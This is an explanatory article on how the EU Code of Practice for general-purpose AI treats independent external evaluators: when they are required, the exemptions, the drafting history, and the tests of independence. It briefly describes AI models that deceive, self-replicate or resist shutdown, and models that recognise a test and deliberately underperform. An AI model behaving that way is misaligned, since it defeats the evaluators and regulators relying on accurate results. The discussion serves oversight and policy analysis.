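# Qualification requirements for independent external evaluators in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

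## The EU Code of Practice and its place for outside evaluators

The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, Safety and Security, applies to developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter commit, among other things, to having those models tested by outside evaluators who are independent and "adequately qualified".

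### The models in question

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction for the public, describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere, with four levels of risk for AI systems according to their use. A single general-purpose model can serve thousands of uses, so the Act has separate rules for such models. According to the definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. As a working test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

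The law imposes heavier duties for a subset of these models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. The law again uses training compute as a proxy and presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold, though the Commission is reviewing that figure. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

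### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This evaluation includes adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

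That list doesn't specify who does the testing. The closest the Act comes is *Recital 114* in its preamble, which mentions adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The "or" allows a provider to do all the testing itself, so an explicit duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the Code.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the common methods, including question-and-answer sets, red-teaming (testers acting as attackers), simulations, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help.

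Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new model could break into company networks. An evaluator builds an isolated mock office network with known security flaws, tells the model to fetch a particular file and counts the successes over a hundred attempts. A low count may mean that the model lacks the skill. But the model may also have refused because the request looked criminal, been given poor tools by the evaluator, or recognised the test and held back. Only the first explanation is reassuring. Signatories therefore commit to techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", which means getting less out of a model than a determined attacker would. Telling these explanations apart takes skill, which is a large part of why the evaluator's qualifications matter.

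### The legal weight of the Code

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The second paragraph of Article 55 does not support the common claim that signing gives a company a full legal presumption of conformity, which would require a regulator to treat it as compliant until proven otherwise. The paragraph says that providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request, for use in applying EU law. Compliance with one "grants providers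 the presumption of conformity", but only for the obligations that the standard covers. The sentence on codes has no equivalent wording.

The Code's first objective is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance, but the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Adherence also requires more than signing, so a company that signs the Code and then ignores the commitments on testing has demonstrated nothing about its testing.

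The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes to compliance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

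This leaves open whether a company that has not signed the Code must use external testers. The company could argue that its internal tests satisfy Article 55, and the "or" in Recital 114 would support that argument. The Commission could answer that the state of the art now includes external testing. That answer looks somewhat weaker on the text, because Article 55 uses "state of the art" to describe protocols and tools, not the people who apply them. The Commission would still decide, in the first instance, whether the company's alternative was adequate.

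Signatories have less room for interpretation because they accept that all commitments in the chapter "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks" and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. Reading "adequately qualified" to include testers who could not find the risk in question would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, bringing that chapter's signatories to 22. It has therefore made the same commitments on outside evaluators as OpenAI or Google, but has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The list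 was slightly longer at the start, when Kroet (2025) reported about 26 companies among the first to sign.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, saying that it restricts innovation. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies either, and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on the list in September 2026. The Code's commitments on outside evaluators therefore apply to most of the leading American developers and none of the leading Chinese ones.

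The commitments on evaluators also do not apply to a signatory until it has a model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

### Four specified risks

Every signatory with a model in the class must assess it for four "specified systemic risks", which Appendix 1.4 of the Code sets out:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, usually shortened to CBRN. The model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to design, acquire or release a weapon.
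- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation. Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, particularly over long conversations in which the targets do not notice the influence.

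Signatories must also search for systemic risks beyond these four, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The division matters for evaluators because the Code ties their qualification to the particular risk they assess. Appendix 3.5 calls for "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk", with "risk" in the singular. Virologists who can judge whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice are not necessarily qualified to test whether it would resist shutdown. A provider may need several outside evaluators for one model, or a single organisation with several kinds of specialist on its staff.

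### The outside parties in the Code

The Code gives work to four kinds of outsider, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Outside party | Provision | When they work | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators before release | Appendix 3.5 | During the full risk assessment that a model must pass before release, and when the provider repeats it | The model, with regard to a given systemic risk |
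| Evaluators after release | Measure 3.5 | While the model is on the market | The released model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards |
| Security reviewers | Appendix 4.5 | Regularly, if the provider's internal expertise is inadequate | The provider's defences against theft of the model and unauthorised access |
| External assurance providers | Measure 8.1 | As appropriate | The provider's processes for managing risk |

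Before release, the provider has to secure "adequately qualified" evaluators, subject to two exceptions. Measure 3.5 sets looser terms for the period after release and does not use the phrase "adequately qualified". The provider gives free access to an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators, whom it selects from applicants using criteria it publishes. An organisation could in principle meet one company's criteria for testing a released model but not the conditions for testing the next model before release.

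Security reviewers look at the company's systems, so a conventional cybersecurity firm with no experience of testing AI models could do the job well. External assurance providers (the Code's example is third-party auditors) help tell a company's board whether its risk management is adequate, and they need not test any models themselves.

Measure 8.1 also differs in referring only to "external" assurance. Evaluators and security reviewers must be "independent external", which the Code's glossary defines as free from financial, operational and management dependence on the company. As worded, Measure 8.1 allows an auditor to serve without passing the independence test that an evaluator must pass.

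The term "independent external evaluator" therefore applies only to those who test models under Appendix 3.5 or Measure 3.5. It does not cover the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92 of the Act, because they evaluate models on the regulator's behalf.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the year between as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

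The Act now gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself and require access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures up to withdrawal from the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the fines at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

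The Commission uses these powers to enforce the Act, and considers the Code as evidence. If a signatory skips external evaluation and neither exception applies, the Commission assesses whether the company has still met Article 55, and the company can no longer cite the Code in its favour on that point.

The Commission has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the unit that holds the new powers. A team of that size is unlikely to test every leading model in depth for four risks, so it will probably rely on what providers and their outside evaluators report. The AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

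## When a provider must use an outside evaluator

By default, Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a signatory to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" regarding the systemic risk. These evaluations add to the signatory's own tests and cannot replace them. The Code exempts a signatory if its model is about as safe as an accepted reference model, or if it searched for an evaluator and failed to appoint one.

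### The moments when the duty applies

The duty to use an outside evaluator is part of the full risk assessment, in which a company identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. The company must complete this assessment before it places the model on the market. During development it only has to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at points it sets in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain level. Appendix 3 does not apply to these, so they don't require an outside evaluator. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months before an outside evaluator has to see it, unless the lighter tests find something that calls for a full assessment.

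After release, the duty applies again whenever the company has to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains its risk assessment to the AI Office. New tools for the model, a serious incident or a better test method can all require an update. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The company may reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", so an outside evaluation from March can still count in September if nothing relevant has changed.

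### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if it can show that its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The exemption exists because a company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an accepted model may learn little from a second round of expert testing.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this visibility for the company's own models, and for other models only if the company has all the information it would need to assess them fully, including the parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training).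 There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. In practice, the reference model will almost always be one of the company's own, because competitors rarely share that much information.

The July 2025 cut-off leaves a gap because a model that was on the market before then can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it and the AI Office never received a report on it. The gap should matter less each year, since a provider can only use such a reference for a new model that is no more capable than a model from mid-2025.

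With a reference in hand, the company compares the new model with it in three tests:

1. **Scenarios.** After identifying the risks of the new model, the company does not reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario", meaning a materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. **Benchmarks.** On relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
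3. **Other differences.** The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or surroundings that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The new model must pass all three. If measurements are noisy or information about the reference model is incomplete, the company must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so poor data should make the exemption harder to obtain.

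An invented example shows how the tests work together. A company has a reference model that passed its full assessment, and wants to release two new models, A and B. It compares all three models on three cyber offence benchmarks. Scores on the same benchmark vary by about half a percentage point between runs.

| Benchmark (share of tasks solved) | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
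| Finding flaws in code | 62.0% | 58.0% | 55.0% |
| Writing working exploits | 35.0% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Taking over a mock network | 18.0% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| Average | 38.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% |

Model A passes the benchmark test even though its score for exploits is 0.2 points above the reference's, because that difference is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Model B fails, although its average equals the reference's and two of its scores are lower. The Code requires that the scores "are all lower than or equal" to the reference's, so a lower score in one skill cannot offset a higher score in another. The company could not easily call the gain minor either, because Model B takes over the mock network 50% more often than the reference does. Model B therefore needs an outside evaluation for cyber offence.

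Suppose Model A is a smaller version of the reference model, with the same tools and safeguards, and the company foresees no new way of misusing it. Model A then passes the other two tests and is exempt. If the company instead lets Model A work unattended for days on customers' computers, it may not be exempt, even though its benchmark scores stay the same, because working unattended could allow an attack scenario that the reference model did not have.

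The result holds only for cyber offence, because a model is similarly safe "with regard to a systemic risk". Model A might still need outside testing for biological risks if it had learned more virology than the reference model. Under the glossary, each comparison also covers a single version of each model, so a version with additional tools needs its own comparison.

Most new flagship models will not qualify for the exemption, since companies usually release them because they score higher than the last one. The exemption will mainly help with smaller variants and minor updates. The wording of Appendix 2 suggests that a company cannot let many negligible increases add up to a large one by using each exempt model as the reference for the next. It describes an exempt model as one with "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, while a reference model released since July 2025 must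 have completed that assessment. However, the Code does not explicitly rule out such chains.

The company makes the comparison itself without prior approval, but must justify the result in its Model Report. If the model qualifies for the exemption, the company also doesn't have to publish a summary of that report, so outside researchers may have no way to check whether the model should have qualified.

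### When the reference model loses its status

A reference model can turn out to be less safe than the company thought. For example, criminals might find a reliable way around its safeguards, giving reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Every model that relied on the comparison then loses its basis for the exemption, and the company has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it had skipped, including the outside evaluation.

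Appendix 2 does not require the company to withdraw the dependent model during the six months. That is a long time for a model already in wide use, but the company's other duties continue. The Code gives a serious incident involving the reference model as one example of grounds for updating the dependent model's own report. If the company finds that the dependent model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must still take measures such as restricting or recalling the model.

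### The failed search

The other exemption covers a company that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts" and "promptly notifying identified evaluators". The Code gives one example of a sufficient effort, a public call open for 20 business days. It introduces this example with "such as", so a company could search in some other way. A company that approached evaluators only a week before launch would have difficulty showing that its search was early.

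Evaluators need prompt notice so they can free up staff and prepare their tests. A company that finds a suitable organisation and then waits two months to contact it cannot blame the resulting lack of time on a shortage of evaluators. Small and mid-sized signatories may ask the AI Office for support or resources.

The word "appoint" makes the exemption broader than it was in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which reserved it for companies that "fail to identify" a qualified assessor after a good-faith effort. Under the final wording, a company could be exempt even if it found a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint it, perhaps because the evaluator was busy or the two sides could not agree on a contract. That is sensible when the evaluator turns the work down, but less so when the company offers terms that no serious evaluator would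 accept. The Code sets no standard for the terms, so the AI Office would have to rely on the Code's general rule that it be interpreted according to its purpose.

A company that can't find an outside evaluator may still release its model, but it must "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Suppose the company's limit is a model that completes 40% of a set of attack tasks, and its own testers measure 31%. If an outside evaluation confirmed that figure, a safety margin of five points might be enough, and the cautious estimate would be 36%. Without that confirmation, the company might need a margin of ten points, and the estimate of 41% would be over the limit. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so another company could add a single point and release the model.

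### Strict criteria and the incentive to fail

To be adequately qualified, an evaluator needs expertise and appropriate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. It must also be independent of the company. Each condition makes a good evaluation more likely, but it also reduces the number of candidates. Because the exemption applies when no candidate qualifies, strict criteria make it easier to use. A company that wants to avoid outside testing has a reason to interpret every condition as strictly as possible, reject all applicants and report that its search failed.

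This tactic has limits. A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask who applied and why the company rejected them. The company would struggle to defend rejecting an applicant whose experience matches that of its own testers. The Code also asks for "adequate" qualification and "appropriate" security, which are lower standards than the best available. But it does not expressly require the company to list rejected applicants in the report, so the AI Office may not learn about them unless it asks.

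Under looser criteria, a company could satisfy the duty with an evaluator too inexperienced to find the danger, and the Model Report would then show a reassuring result from an outside evaluation. A company that searches and finds no qualified evaluator must at least count the missing evaluation as uncertainty. A larger supply of qualified evaluators would weaken the incentive without loosening the criteria.

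### One evaluator or one for each risk

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk". A signatory must assess at least the four specified risks, and the wording leaves some doubt whether outside evaluators must test the model for each of them or one evaluation for one risk is enough.

Several provisions support the reading that each systemic risk needs outside testing. Under Commitment 3, companies analyse "each identified systemic risk", partly through model evaluations, and Appendix 3 sets out how to carry these out. In that context, "the systemic risk" most naturally means whichever risk the company is analysing. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies risk by risk, which would make little sense if an outside evaluation of any one risk satisfied the whole duty.

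The reporting rules, however, suggest that a company does not need an outside evaluator for every risk. Under Measure 7.4, a company must justify the absence of outside evaluation "if no independent external evaluator was involved", and must explain its choice of evaluator if "at least one" was. A company that hired one evaluator for cyber offence and none for the other three risks would not have to justify the absence. Samwald and colleagues also wrote "for each identified systemic risk" in Measure 7.6, where they clearly meant all of them, but did not use that phrase in Appendix 3.5. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also paraphrases the requirement without separating the risks, describing evaluators as assessing models "for systemic risk".

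The risk-by-risk reading is stronger. The reporting rule can be incomplete without changing the duty. The alternative would also let a company use an outside evaluator only for the risk where it expected the best result and leave the others to its own staff. Under the risk-by-risk reading, one organisation can evaluate all four risks if it has the expertise, but the company has to search for another evaluator for any risk that organisation can't cover. A company might easily find an evaluator for cybersecurity, fail to find one for harmful manipulation, and rely on the failed-search exemption for manipulation alone.

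### From the first draft to the final text

The rule changed considerably between November 2024 and July 2025. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* described this as a new feature. The draft had no exemption for similar models or for providers that searched for an evaluator and failed to find one, and its drafters were still asking the public what an appropriate evaluator would be.

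In December 2024 the second draft limited the duty to some of a model's risks. A company would have needed outside assessment of a risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A company with a strong internal team and a model similar to a competitor's could thus have avoided outside assessment entirely. The chairs of the drafting groups explained in the European Commission's document that providers feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" and considered the field of evaluators too young for strict mandates. Other participants had pressed for mandatory testing before release. The chairs presented their compromise as consistent with Recital 114 of the Act.

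The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) restored outside assessment as the default. Signatories would obtain independent external risk assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude", but found the draft's safeguards as a whole considerably weaker than the first draft's.

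The final text kept the default but narrowed the task. The third draft covered "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while Appendix 3.5 requires only the model evaluations. An outside evaluator therefore has to test the model, but need not judge the company's whole case that the risk is acceptable. The duty also moved from its own commitment to an appendix. The comparison with other models became stricter than in the second draft, because the reference model must now be one the company knows well, rather than any similar model on the market.

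### Industry's objections and the replies

In the last round of drafting, an industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that outside assessment should be optional rather than the default. It cited Recital 114, which lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate, and argued that a mandate in the Code would therefore go beyond the law.

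The submission reads the recital correctly, but that is not enough to support its objection, because a company that opposes outside testing can decline to sign the Code. The objection is stronger in practice, since the advantages of signing may leave companies feeling that they have little real choice.

On practical grounds, the submission argued that qualified assessors are few, the science of evaluation is young, and there are as yet no established criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid. It said compulsory assessment would therefore use up limited risk-management resources for uncertain benefit. It proposed that the Code only encourage outside assessment, and only when the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. That would have been weaker than even the second draft, in which either additional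 risk or a lack of expertise was enough.

Companies were also concerned about confidentiality, because an unreleased model is among their most valuable secrets and they were used to giving a few chosen assessors access under strict security terms. The Code partly addresses this concern. To qualify, an evaluator must have information security in place and, where needed, a confidentiality agreement.

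Soder and Oueslati (2025) answered many of these points in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for interface, a European think tank on technology policy. They argued mainly that conflicts of interest can distort testing, because testers of AI models have wide discretion over method, and a company that tests only its own product can use it, knowingly or not, to get a favourable result. They noted that EU law already requires outside checks on ordinary products such as syringes and boilers, and yearly outside audits of very large online platforms, even though the field of platform auditors was also young.

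The comparison with boilers is weaker than it looks, because boiler inspectors can apply settled engineering standards, which AI evaluators mostly lack. The comparison with platforms is closer. The lack of settled standards is a poor argument for relying on internal testing alone, because it affects a company's own tests just as much.

Soder and Oueslati replied that outside assessment is cheap for companies that spend millions or billions on training. This answers the objection about money better than the one about time, since a four-week search followed by testing can delay a release. They added that a lack of independent evaluation harms small European firms that build products on these models, because those firms have too little bargaining power to demand assurances from the developer.

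They argued that demand would ease the shortage of assessors, because new evaluation organisations will enter the market only if they can count on work. They proposed that the Code require outside assessment by default and exempt a company only if it could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The exemption would allow for the shortage, and fewer companies would qualify for it as the market grew.

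The final Code is closer to this proposal than to the industry submission. It makes outside evaluation the default, and its example of 20 business days matches the proposed four weeks. But Soder and Oueslati wanted a failed search to be the only exemption, while the Code also exempts similarly safe models and gives the period only as an example. The Code does not create the pre-approval regime that providers had feared. An outside evaluator cannot veto a release, and the company only has to explain in its Model Report whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision.

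## What counts as independence from the provider

An outside evaluator cannot block a release, so its work matters only if others trust its findings. They would have little reason to trust them if the provider could punish the evaluator for an unwelcome result. The Code guards against this with its definition of "independent external".

### The definition

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as "a natural or legal person", so a single expert can qualify as well as an organisation. The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its "associates". The Code does not define the three kinds of dependence, but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear. An evaluator depends on a company financially if it could not pay its staff without the company's money. It depends on the company operationally if it needs the company's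 servers, employees or services to function. It depends on the company for management if the company can appoint or instruct the people who run it.

The word "associates" is harder to interpret. In accounting, an associate is a company over which an investor has significant influence but not control, and accountants usually presume such influence from a stake of 20%. On that reading, the definition covers companies that the signatory partly owns, but not the signatory's owners. An evaluator that depended on funding from the signatory's parent company would then formally count as independent. The AI Office could prevent this by reading "associates" more loosely, since a parent and its subsidiary usually have the same commercial interest in a favorable report.

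The evaluator must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". The word "otherwise" suggests that dependence is itself a form of control. On that reading, an evaluator is too dependent when the dependence gives the Signatory control over what the evaluator concludes.

The definition ends with "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". In the Code, "including" introduces "the minimum required", so both items are compulsory. An evaluator with no conflict-of-interest policy does not meet the definition, even if nobody has ever tried to influence it. The Code gives no examples of contractual safeguards, but an obvious one is a clause requiring the company to pay the full fee whatever the result.

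### Independence and adequate qualification

Independence and adequate qualification are separate tests, so expertise cannot make up for a lack of independence. None of the three conditions for adequate qualification concerns independence. If a provider moved its best safety testers into a subsidiary, the subsidiary could meet all three and still not be independent. An evaluator can also be independent without being qualified, such as a retired judge who has no ties to the provider but cannot test a model for cyber offence.

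The separation can also limit what the company tells the AI Office. Under Measure 7.4, the company must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report "based on the qualification criteria". Read literally, those criteria are the three conditions, so the company can justify its choice without disclosing how much it pays the evaluator or whether either one's staff used to work for the other. The AI Office can ask for this information, but the Code does not expressly require the company to provide it unprompted.

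### Dependence and payment

The definition forbids dependence but does not mention payment. Accepting a company's support probably does not disqualify an evaluator, because the Code obliges companies to give outside evaluators "other resources", and its list of resources for evaluation teams includes budgets for computing and engineering. It would make little sense to require this support and then disqualify everyone who received it. A company could still argue for an extreme reading in which any payment creates some dependence, because the Code requires "no" dependence.

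The definition does not limit the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one company. It requires no cooling-off period before someone who leaves a company may evaluate it, and it does not require companies to rotate evaluators after some years. It also does not prohibit an evaluator from selling other services to the company it evaluates.

Without such rules, the most useful question is probably whether the evaluator could carry on with its work if the company withdrew its support tomorrow. If it would have to close or shrink drastically, it depends on the company. The invented cases below show how useful this question is.

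### Fees from one provider

Suppose an evaluator has a yearly income of €10 million, and one provider pays €500,000 of it, or 5%. The evaluator could survive losing that client, so it is financially independent in any ordinary sense. But if that money paid for the whole team that tests the provider's models, those employees might still fear for their jobs. The evaluator could address this in its conflict-of-interest policy, for example by guaranteeing them other work.

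If the provider pays €6 million, or 60% of the evaluator's income, the evaluator would probably have to dismiss more than half its staff after losing the contract. That is financial dependence unless the evaluator can absorb the loss, which savings covering two years of spending might allow. The 60% would also be weaker evidence of dependence if it came from a single large study in a decade when income was otherwise balanced across funders.

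Fixed limits on the share of an evaluator's fees that comes from one provider would be easier to apply. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that other fields typically treat an auditor's independence as threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. They doubt these figures suit AI, which has few leading developers to serve as clients, and suggest the limit may need to be higher.

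The arithmetic supports a higher limit. An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from providers needs seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income, and eleven to keep each below 10%. If grants cover half its income, it needs four and six. Several contributors to the paper work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from a higher limit, but there is a shortage of clients.

Another approach is to stop the provider from paying the evaluator directly. Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy among the options. They do not yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well each works. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the leading AI companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the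 first capital.

Such a fund would fit the definition well, because the Code refers to dependence on "the Signatory" in the singular. If ten companies contributed equally and none could direct the money, no single company would have much influence over the evaluator. The evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole. The definition does not cover that dependence, though it might matter if the evaluator's findings supported stricter rules for everyone.

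### Free model credits

Many evaluators use credits that let them run a company's models for free. Credits for the required evaluation itself cannot count as forbidden dependence, because the Code requires the company to provide access and adequate computing budgets. The case is less clear if the evaluator also receives €2 million of credits a year for its general research and the company can cancel them at any time. If the evaluator could not afford to replace them, a critical report would put most of its research at risk. That looks like operational dependence, even though the company pays the evaluator no money.

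*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It examines who controls the computing power, funding and model access behind twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by government AI safety institutes. It classes a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot take it back during the funded period, and a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

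In Adan and colleagues' cases, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue testing without a supplier's approval. Their projects also differ considerably from a commercial test of an unreleased model. Still, the distinction between support that a company can withdraw at will and support that it cannot is useful for applying the Code. The company in the example could largely solve the problem by committing the credits for three years, with no right to cancel them because of a report.

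### Staff who used to work for the provider

Suppose a cybersecurity expert left the provider four months ago, now works for the evaluator and still owns €400,000 of the provider's shares. Former employment alone does not make the expert dependent, because the provider no longer pays or manages them. The shares are a bigger problem, since their value could fall if the evaluation goes badly for the provider. The expert may also hope to return to the provider, or may have built the safeguards the evaluator will test.

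Independence depends partly on whether the evaluator is an individual or an organisation. The dependence test applies personally to an expert who works alone, and someone with most of their savings in the provider's shares would struggle to pass it. If the same expert were one of twenty employees, the organisation could still be independent, provided that its policy kept the expert from influencing the conclusions.

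Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They accept that a long wait could exclude too many people with relevant experience, since much of it is inside the companies. As a compromise, recent employees could do a narrow technical task as subcontractors while someone else leads the work. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company directly, and everyone else should disclose theirs. Former employees may not be able to sell their shares quickly, since many AI companies are private.

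### A donor who owns the provider's shares

Suppose a donor gives an evaluator €4 million a year, 40% of the evaluator's income, and owns €500 million of the provider's shares. If a critical report delayed a release and the shares fell by 2%, the donor would lose €10 million, as much as it donates in two and a half years, so it has a financial interest in the result.

The evaluator still passes the dependence test as worded, because the donor it depends on is a shareholder, which is neither the signatory nor, in the accounting sense, one of its subsidiaries or associates. The requirement to be free from control covers only control by the signatory. It would apply if the donor acted for the signatory, for instance as a member of its board, but it probably wouldn't apply otherwise.

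The remaining requirement is a "suitable" conflict-of-interest policy. A policy that ignored the source of 40% of the evaluator's income would hardly be suitable. A suitable one might require the evaluator to disclose the donor's shareholding and give the donor no say over which models it tests. It could also require the grant to run for several years, so that the donor could not withdraw the money after a bad report. A donor who owns the provider's shares only through a broad index fund raises much less concern, because the provider makes up a small part of the fund.

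### The provider's right to review the report

Companies often want to read an evaluator's report before publication. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the company can do with the draft.

Suppose the evaluator writes in the draft that the model completed 42 of 100 attack tasks. The company points out that six of the failed attempts crashed because of a server fault, and the evaluator changes the result to 42 of 94. This makes the report more accurate, though the success rate rises to 45%, which is slightly worse for the company. Brundage and colleagues support this kind of fact-checking at set points in the process, with a record of what the company said and how the evaluator responded. The company may also need to remove trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker.

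An evaluator does not meet the definition of independence if its contract gives the company control over its conclusions, even if the company never uses that power. For example, the contract might let the company insist that the evaluator describe the model's help to attackers as "limited" when the evaluator concluded that it was "substantial".

It is harder to say whether an evaluator is independent if the company can block publication. The definition mentions conclusions and recommendations, so a company could argue that the evaluator is still free to reach its own conclusions, even if nobody outside the company reads them. This argument is weak if the company can also withhold the conclusions from the AI Office, because the evaluation then does little to help anyone else assess the risk. It is somewhat stronger if the AI Office receives the full report and the company withholds only the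 public version.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns reviews with deep access to a company's systems, staff and documents, warns that too much company control over an evaluator's notes or records could also undermine independence. An evaluator that cannot keep its notes may be unable to defend a conclusion the company disputes.

### A government institute

A government institute that tests AI models can usually show financial and managerial independence most easily, because taxpayers fund it and ministers or officials run it. It should pass the dependence test unless it takes money from the provider or relies on the provider's staff.

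A government institute can still be partial. If its minister is trying to persuade the provider under evaluation to build a €10 billion data centre in the country, the minister has a reason to prefer a mild report. If the government is promoting a domestic competitor instead, it has a reason to prefer a harsh one. The Code's definition covers neither situation, because it concerns control by the signatory and this pressure comes from the minister. Brundage and colleagues set a broader standard, under which auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence.

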